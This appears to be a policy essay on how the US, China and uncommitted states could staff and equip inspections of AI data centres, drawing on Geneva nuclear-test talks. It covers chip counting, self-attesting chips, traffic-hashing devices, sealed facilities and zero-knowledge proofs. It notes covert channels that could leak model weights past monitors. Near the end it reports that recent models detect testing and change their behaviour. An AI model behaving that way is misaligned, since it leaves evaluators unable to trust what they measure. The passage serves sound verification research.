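Researchers have written a lot about such inspections since 2025, but mostly about the equipment. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, interviewed 18 experts and described more than 20 methods of checking, but left open which organizations should use them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight detailed proposals, but only on whether the technology could work. Seven of the eight include on-site inspectors, so almost any scheme would have to decide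 who the inspectors are.

### What inspectors need to see and what the host must hide

Inspectors have to find out whether the host used its declared computers as it said it did, and whether it has any undeclared ones.

Inspectors would start by counting chips. Counting at a declared site is easy, but nobody has a complete list of the world's chips to check the totals against. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI estimated that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips, traced 15.7 million to named companies and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would hold about 0.05 percent of the world total.

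Power use gives a rough check on the number of chips a site declares. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, or one kilowatt per chip, so inspectors would have reason to question a site that declared 5,000 and drew 10 megawatts. But power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no published study of how often they would raise false alarms. Software that combines power with other measurements has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but only where operators were not trying to disguise it.

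Records of training runs are the most useful evidence and the most dangerous to share. To show that it trained a model as declared, the host would have to produce the code, the data and the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, and a large model's weights may take up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Seismograph records from a Soviet control post would not have contained anything comparable for a foreign technician to steal.

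The same computers may also hold customers' private data or do military work. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes inspecting only the largest clusters, with inspections designed to protect trade secrets. This would spare many small companies, but the largest clusters probably hold the most valuable secrets.

Baker and colleagues consider the location of a data centre less sensitive than the contents of its computers. They acknowledge that an enemy could use a list of sites to choose targets, but point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. Governments may find that precedent less reassuring after the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites.

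### Who could be neutral

At Geneva both sides agreed to divide the staff into thirds. An AI inspectorate could do the same, with one third from the United States and its allies, one third from China and its partners, and one third from uncommitted states, though the last third would be the hardest to fill.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites 2025 figures on clusters of GPUs, the chips that do most AI work. The United States had about three quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China had about 15 percent. The remaining share, roughly 10 percent, included American allies such as Britain and Japan, so the uncommitted states had less than that.

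Expertise is harder to count. Baker and colleagues counted the people credited by companies for three American models or model families: 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. The companies define a contributor differently, and the figures exclude Chinese laboratories and data-centre staff. Still, they suggest that only a few thousand people have helped train a leading model, and these people have worked for the companies that inspectors would visit.

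This creates a conflict of interest that Geneva did not have. An engineer on loan from an American AI company might be loyal to her government, her employer or both, and a Chinese competitor would have reason to fear any of these. Even a government body with its own experts may have recruited them from industry. tomsmilton (2026), in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, proposes that Britain specialise in this field and notes that its AI Security Institute drew technical staff from American developers. Beijing would be unlikely to accept those staff as neutral.

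The supply of chips is even more one-sided. Besides TSMC and ASML, Koopmanschap and Barten list only three makers of the fast memory that AI chips need: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China. The British government's science advisers, the CST, estimate that designing a leading chip costs $50 million to $100 million and building a factory costs about $20 billion. A country such as Brazil could therefore pay to design its own chip but would probably need a foreign factory to make it. Simple monitoring devices do not need the most advanced chips, which would make this dependence less serious.

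A rule of equal thirds could hide these differences. Suppose an inspectorate had 300 specialists, 100 from each group. Uncommitted states have plenty of technicians who could count chips, check seals and read meters, but far fewer people who could tell whether training code does what its owner claims. If their 100 specialists did all the routine checks and almost none of the code analysis, the Americans and Chinese would control the analysis even though the totals were equal. To prevent this, the rule would have to apply separately to each kind of work, and some analytical posts might then stay empty for years.

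Parity between the United States and China would be easier. Gomes notes that in January 2025, despite American export controls, China's DeepSeek released a model that it said rivalled the leading systems. Each country has enough experts to check the other's work.

### Inspectors from the rival state

If nobody is neutral, each side can inspect the other. A visit to a declared data centre might work as follows:

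1. The inspecting state names its team, and the host checks the names.
2. Host officials escort the inspectors throughout, as Baker and colleagues say they have done for decades in nuclear arms control.
3. The inspectors count a random sample of chips, check the seals and open a few servers.
4. Guards search them for storage devices on the way out.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors would probably install their own cameras, pointed at the chips, to show that nobody removes or alters them between visits. Both sides would also monitor the entrances through which chips pass. The study rates this joint monitoring as highly feasible and less than two years away.

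Escorts and searches protect stored data fairly well, but they cannot stop an experienced engineer from learning something from the cabling and cooling. Equipment is a greater risk, as the hidden antennas in Iraq showed. Inspectors who repair their own cameras could hide a bug in any spare part, but if the host does the repairs, the inspectors can no longer trust the pictures. Baker and colleagues suggest that the host take apart a random sample of devices. But if one of the inspectors' 100 cameras were bugged, a host that dismantled ten would have only a one in ten chance of finding it.

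Those odds may still deter a government that has a lot to lose. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft of a monitoring system, argues that a state cheating in secret has to succeed every time, because the other side needs to catch it only once. The draft also suggests the host could require inspectors of different backgrounds, who would watch one another. This would make it harder to bribe or recruit a single member, but help less if one intelligence service had chosen the whole team.

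Some checks need no visit. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes video tours that an auditor directs remotely, and a newer method that times a chip's replies to a trusted server. If a reply that only that chip can produce arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal could make a longer round trip in that time. Whoever owned the server or had put the identifying key in the chip would have some control over the evidence.

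### Chips that report on themselves

AI chips could also record their own work. When such a chip starts, it checks a digital signature and loads only approved basic software, which logs the code and data the chip uses. The chip then signs a certificate with a secret key stored inside it, and inspectors compare the certificate with the host's declaration. A related feature, confidential computing, could let inspectors run an agreed test on a model and see only the result.

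*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that work only with a signed licence. Thousands of small circuits on each chip would check the licence, so an attacker would have to defeat many of them. Ansari reports that 10,000 such circuits would take up less than 1 percent of an H100.

Whoever signs the licences could shut down a data centre by refusing to renew them. The company that sells a chip normally has equivalent power through its approval of software, and Nvidia is American. Baker and colleagues suggest that a chosen inspecting body could approve software instead, and that several parties should have to agree before anyone enforces a rule through the chips.

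Such an arrangement would bring back the dispute of 1961. Engineers could build it with any of several voting rules, but the governments would still have to choose one. Suppose the United States, China and an uncommitted state each held a key. If every licence needed all three signatures, any one of them could turn off the chips by refusing to sign. If turning the chips off needed all three, any one could protect a violator. If two were enough, the uncommitted state would decide whenever the other two disagreed.

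The two sides would also have to trust the chip itself. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, found that no single technique protects sufficiently against tampering during design and manufacture. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that 55 vulnerabilities came to light in 2024 in the relevant security features of Intel and its rival AMD. New software can correct some faults, but a hardware fault usually requires a new chip. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion and give the supplier a second chance to tamper with the chips.

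### Equipment that neither side has to trust

At Geneva, American officials doubted that anyone could make an instrument tamperproof. In decades of arms control talks, the United States and Russia never agreed on a chip design that both could trust, according to *If you can't trust then verify*. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, therefore designed a device that does not need one. It would sit on the cables between a data centre and the outside world, where each side would use its own processors to check the other's:

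1. All traffic entering or leaving passes through the device.
2. The device overwrites spare parts of each message, where the host could hide information, with random numbers. It also releases messages on a fixed schedule, so that their timing cannot carry a code.
3. It calculates a hash of the traffic, a short string that works like a fingerprint. Anyone with the original data can recalculate the hash, but nobody can work back from it to the data.
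4. The inspecting side receives only the hashes. A simple optical part splits the beam and gives the host an identical copy, so the host can check that nothing else is leaving.
5. Later the inspecting side picks some hashes at random. The host must put the matching data into a sealed facility, where computers check whether they fit the declared work.

Both sides produce the random numbers together. Each chooses a 0 or a 1 in secret, commits to it and then reveals it. If the two match, the result is 0, and if they differ, it is 1. Neither side can steer the result, because each has to choose before seeing the other's number.

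Inspectors could learn a lot from a small sample. If the host has falsified a fraction p of its records, the chance that k random checks will find at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks would find at least one false record about 96 percent of the time. The number of checks needed does not depend on the size of the data centre.

The design still has a large gap. An AI model's answers can vary slightly when the same computation is run again, and the host could hide information in those variations. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that they could carry about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word). At that rate, 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Cankaya and colleagues expect developers to narrow the gap by making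 the answers exactly repeatable. The design also works only if no other connection leaves the building, so it still needs guards and cameras.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* proposes that both sides inspect only the simple optical parts. If a part needed destructive testing, technicians could swap it out and take it to a laboratory. Nobody could reprogram the traffic monitors, but the software in the sealed facility would need updates. If both sides had to sign each new version, either could keep an outdated test in use by refusing.

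### Checking a claim without seeing the data

Baker and colleagues suggest how two rivals could share a sealed facility. The inspecting side would supply and guard the computers inside it. The host would control the outer room, search people as they left and block radio signals. The host's secrets could enter, but only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail", could leave.

The computers would rerun randomly chosen pieces of the declared training. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a commercial version of this check, in which matching hashes show that nobody has altered the records. The recalculated numbers need only match the recorded ones within a set tolerance, because different machines round differently. Someone has to set that tolerance, knowing that honest hosts will fail if it is too strict and dishonest ones will have room to cheat if it is too loose. The Geneva negotiators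 faced a similar choice over the smallest tremor that would justify an inspection.

A zero-knowledge proof would show mathematically that a statement is true, for example that a particular model produced a particular answer, without revealing anything else about the secret data behind it. For a model with 13 billion weights, one proof takes about 803 seconds on a GPU. By the working draft's calculation, 100 GPUs could produce about 11,000 proofs a day for a fleet of 200,000. If every proof succeeded, inspectors could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of the answers broke the rules. For a model 100 times larger, each proof would take about ten times as much computation. Experts in any country could check the mathematics, so this method is the hardest for one side to capture, but the parties would still have to agree on what the host must prove.

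Few of the proposals say who would certify or maintain the equipment. The table shows what their designs imply.

| Method | Who designs and certifies it | Who updates and repairs it | Who could gain control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival inspectors with cameras | The inspecting side supplies both, and the host examines the cameras. | The inspecting side, under escort | The host, by limiting access |
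| Chips that report on themselves | The chip company, unless both sides can examine the design | The chip company | Whoever holds the signing keys |
| Device on the cables | Both sides agree on the design and build their own processors. | Each side replaces its own processors, and both inspect the optical parts. | The host, if it has a hidden way round the device |
| Sealed facility | The inspecting side supplies the computers, and the host secures the outer room. | Both sides approve new software. | Whoever writes the tests |
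| Zero-knowledge proofs | Cryptographers publish the method, and both sides check it. | Both sides approve changes. | Whoever decides what the host must prove |

### What exists in late 2026

The simplest methods are ready because companies already meter power, keep billing records and film the inside of their data centres. Baker and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute has used confidential computing in a pilot safety test with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

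Engineers have started testing some of the harder methods. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the firm's own pilot, which combines network monitors with recalculation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing is running tests on servers with H100s. A government-funded team attacks Lucid's equipment, controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes, which makes the results more credible than a company's tests of its own product. On 28 July 2026 leading figures from the major AI developers asked the American government to support work on tools for pacing AI development.

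The device on the cables is still a design. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation at about 39 million bits a second, roughly 2,500 times slower than a typical link at the edge of a data centre. They expect a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. In *Hardware AI Governance Lab*, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative planned to publish its first hardware design profile in late 2026 and support working prototypes later.

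Chips that count their own operations are further away. Ansari rated 20 hardware methods and concluded that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. He cites an estimate that such chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of them to be in use. Counting from his paper of April 2026, that would be between late 2031 and 2034. An agreement signed before then would have to rely mostly on people, cameras and equipment added to existing data centres.

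All this work tests whether the equipment functions, not whether Washington and Beijing would let each other install it. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines the possibilities and limits of cooperation between the two countries. Nuclear inspections also took time to develop. The IAEA had existed for thirteen years before it had a standard inspection agreement for states without nuclear weapons.

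### Judging what a model can do

Even with better instruments, inspectors could not measure how dangerous an AI model is the way they can weigh uranium. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that oversight assumes the overseer can evaluate what it oversees, and that this assumption weakens as AI becomes more capable. Recent models can detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour. Full access to the weights and training records does not solve this problem, because nobody can simply read a model's abilities from them.

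If inspectors had to assess what AI models can do, much would depend on their judgment, and their nationality would matter more. An American and a Chinese expert could read the same test results and disagree in good faith about whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Each government would suspect the other's expert of bias, and no measurement could settle the question.

Ansari notes that computing operations can be counted, so an agreement could limit them instead of capability. Someone would still have to judge how far to lower the limit as training methods improve.

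The working draft suggests separating routine checks from judgment. A computer can check whether a company is running a model from an approved list. Deciding whether to add a new model takes judgment, and governments could give that decision to a council or an expert panel that has to publish its reasons, rather than to the inspectors. The draft also suggests keeping the records so that inspectors could examine them again with better software. A cheater would then have to fool future tests as well as present ones, though a late discovery would not undo any harm the model had already done.

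The contrast with nuclear weapons is also easy to exaggerate, because the seismographs of 1958 could not settle every case either. Inspectors could, however, follow up an unclear reading by looking for physical traces of a test. A dangerous ability leaves no such trace in a data centre, so the objection remains strong against any rule that bans models for having dangerous abilities.

Khrushchev's argument is much weaker against a rule that limits the size of training runs or requires companies to run only approved models. Inspectors could check compliance with either rule mostly by counting and recalculating, and two rivals could repeat each other's work. A ban on dangerous models would give inspectors far more discretion, so both governments would fight harder over who the inspectors were.
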